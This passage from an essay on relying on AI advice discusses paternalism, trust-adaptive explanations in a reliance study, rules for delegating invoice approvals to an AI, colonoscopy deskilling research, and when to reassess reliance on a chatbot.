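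The friend could also be wrong. A person who hears a warning can explain that the chatbot was citing a newer guideline, but he can't correct the friend if he doesn't know the friend is interfering.

The paternalist's argument could also justify handing decisions over to AI. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the case for this, which is that people are short-sighted, fail to coordinate, and often don't satisfy their own preferences. If a friend may overrule you because you choose badly, it seems that a more reliable AI may do so too. People could then be forced to follow an AI's decisions even if their only fault was following a chatbot's advice too readily.

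Cosmos Institute replies that people develop judgment by making choices, including bad ones. This is persuasive when the mistake is minor, such as a wasted weekend, but much less so when it is fatal, because the person doesn't survive to learn from it. The better reason not to overrule people is that a warning usually prevents the harm and leaves the decision to them.

Sometimes there is no time for a warning. If a man is about to eat a poisonous mushroom that a chatbot has called edible, a friend may grab the plate and then explain. The friend interrupts him only long enough to tell him the facts.

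Respecting a decision doesn't require anyone to help carry it out. A surgeon can refuse to perform a harmful operation that a chatbot recommended. A hospital may also forbid its doctors to use a chatbot for diagnosis, since the doctors are deciding for other people.

### Helping people to rely on AI better

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI can improve people's reliance by responding to how much they trust it. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, answered again, and learned which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

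Both high and low trust led to mistakes. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried several remedies, which appeared only when a participant's last trust rating was below 5 or above 8:

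| Remedy | Trust rating | Tested on | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons why the AI's answer may be right | Below 5 | Laypeople and doctors | 9–38% less inappropriate reliance, 10–19% better accuracy |
| Reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong | Above 8 | Laypeople and doctors | 19–36% less inappropriate reliance, 8–20% better accuracy |
| A forced 10-second pause after seeing the advice | Above 8 | Laypeople only | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |
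| A 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice | Below 5 | Laypeople only | No clear benefit |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 38%" less inappropriate reliance and a 20% improvement in accuracy, but each figure is the best result of a different remedy. The 38% comes from giving distrustful people reasons to believe the AI, which helped most when laypeople used an overconfident AI. The 20% comes from giving trusting people reasons to doubt it. Both figures cover only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

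A further test on laypeople used a real language model, Llama 3.1, instead of the simulated AI. When their trust was very low or very high, people who saw explanations fitted to it were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who saw none.

The timing of explanations seems to matter. People benefited less from explanations that appeared every time, and doctors who always saw reasons in favour of the AI's answer became less accurate. But outside an experiment, an AI rarely has a measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, with poor results. Their participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas Daniel may wait years to find out how his cancer develops.

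Manipulation is also a risk. The researchers had GPT-4o argue for every option, including the wrong ones, so distrustful people sometimes read a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Srinivasan and Thomason think users should know if an AI is adapting to their trust. Daniel can avoid the problem by asking for the other side himself. If he feels very sure of the chatbot's recommendation, he can ask it for the best case for surgery.

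He could also write down his own view before he opens the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether this helps, because every participant answered first. A written record would at least give him something to compare the advice with and let a later assessor see what he originally thought. But it might make him too reluctant to change his mind.

These remedies take time. A 10-second pause is trivial for Daniel, but a radiologist who paused over each of 200 scans would lose about 33 minutes a day. In the experiment, people who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which would add 50 minutes to her day. If she also read every scan without the AI first, she might lose most of the time it was supposed to save. She could instead read only a random tenth of the scans without the AI first, and pause only when the AI's answer would change the treatment.

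### Handing over a whole class of decisions

Pauses and explanations don't help people who have stopped looking at individual recommendations. For example, a shop owner might approve every invoice payment an AI system suggests. Her only real decision is to set up this standing delegation, so an assessor should judge that decision.

Doctors already have rules for delegating part of their work. In Britain, a surgeon can ask a junior doctor to explain an operation and obtain the patient's consent. According to Allen and colleagues, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects the surgeon to consider how complex and uncertain the matter is and whether anything about the patient is unusual. The junior doctor must be competent, know enough about the procedure, and agree to ask the surgeon for help when necessary. The surgeon is still responsible for making sure the patient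 has consented.

Doctors don't always live up to this. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent without knowing enough about the risks.

The shop owner could adopt similar conditions. She needs evidence that the system is accurate on invoices like hers, and its mistakes should be small enough to absorb or easy to reverse. It also has to pass unusual cases back to her. A good junior doctor notices when a question is too hard, but an AI may not, so she should decide in advance which payments to approve herself, such as any over £500 and any to a new supplier or a changed bank account.

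She also has to check enough payments to notice if something is going wrong. Suppose 2% are wrong. Checking 20 at random gives her a 33% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 100 gives her an 87% chance. If she is out of practice and recognises only half of the errors she sees, her chance with 100 checks falls to 63%.

The arrangement should end on a fixed date unless she renews it, because someone who has stopped paying attention may miss every other sign that she should reconsider. She should also suspend it if her checks find more errors than she expected, or if she can no longer explain what the system is deciding for her.

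A person's reliance on AI can also be incompetent because they delegate too wide a range of decisions. Cosmos Institute describes the "Claude Boys", a joke that spread online in late 2024 about teenagers who constantly ask the chatbot Claude what to do. Hundreds of people then adopted the role. A chatbot can have a good record on invoices, but nobody could measure its record on telling someone what to do, and many of those decisions depend on what the teenager values.

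### Losing the skill to check

The shop owner may get worse at spotting errors because she no longer does the work herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The study covered four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps. They then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

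All 19 doctors were experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 of these colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the study did not record how long they spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies. This might mean that something else had lowered detection, or that the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill.

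Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
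| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were neither clearly better nor clearly worse afterwards than they had been at the start.

The Norwegian study doesn't exactly replicate the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The two studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

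Other evidence is mixed or thin. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI didn't decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treated that evidence as an early signal.

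Even if AI caused the Polish doctors' decline, they may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. Practice alone might not fix that, since they were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. Measuring how well they do without AI and telling them the results would probably help more.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Most people who use a calculator would be slow at long division, and that rarely matters. Losing a skill does matter when other people depend on someone to catch the machine's mistakes. The shop owner can let her bookkeeping get rusty if her accountant checks the payments, but not if the accountant assumes she is checking them.

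### When to reassess

A finding that someone relies on an AI competently applies to a particular person, system and kind of question. They should look at it again when any of these changes:

| Change | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The old error rate may no longer apply | Repeat a saved set of questions with known answers |
| A new domain | A good record on invoices says little about tax disputes | Treat the AI as a new adviser |
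| Higher stakes | The same error rate can cause much more harm | Work out again which checks are worth their cost |
| A change in the person | Illness, lost practice or new priorities can affect how they judge advice | Find out what has changed, and test capacity only if there is a specific reason to doubt it |

Companies sometimes update a chatbot without users noticing, so it makes sense to schedule regular reviews as well. Every six months might suit the shop owner. A woman with dementia who adjusts her insulin on a chatbot's advice may need someone to check on her every week, and again after any illness or change of medication.

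Daniel's surveillance already includes repeat tests, which give him regular chances to reconsider. If a biopsy two years from now shows a more aggressive tumour, he shouldn't rely on the chatbot's original recommendation, because it was for a man with low-risk cancer.
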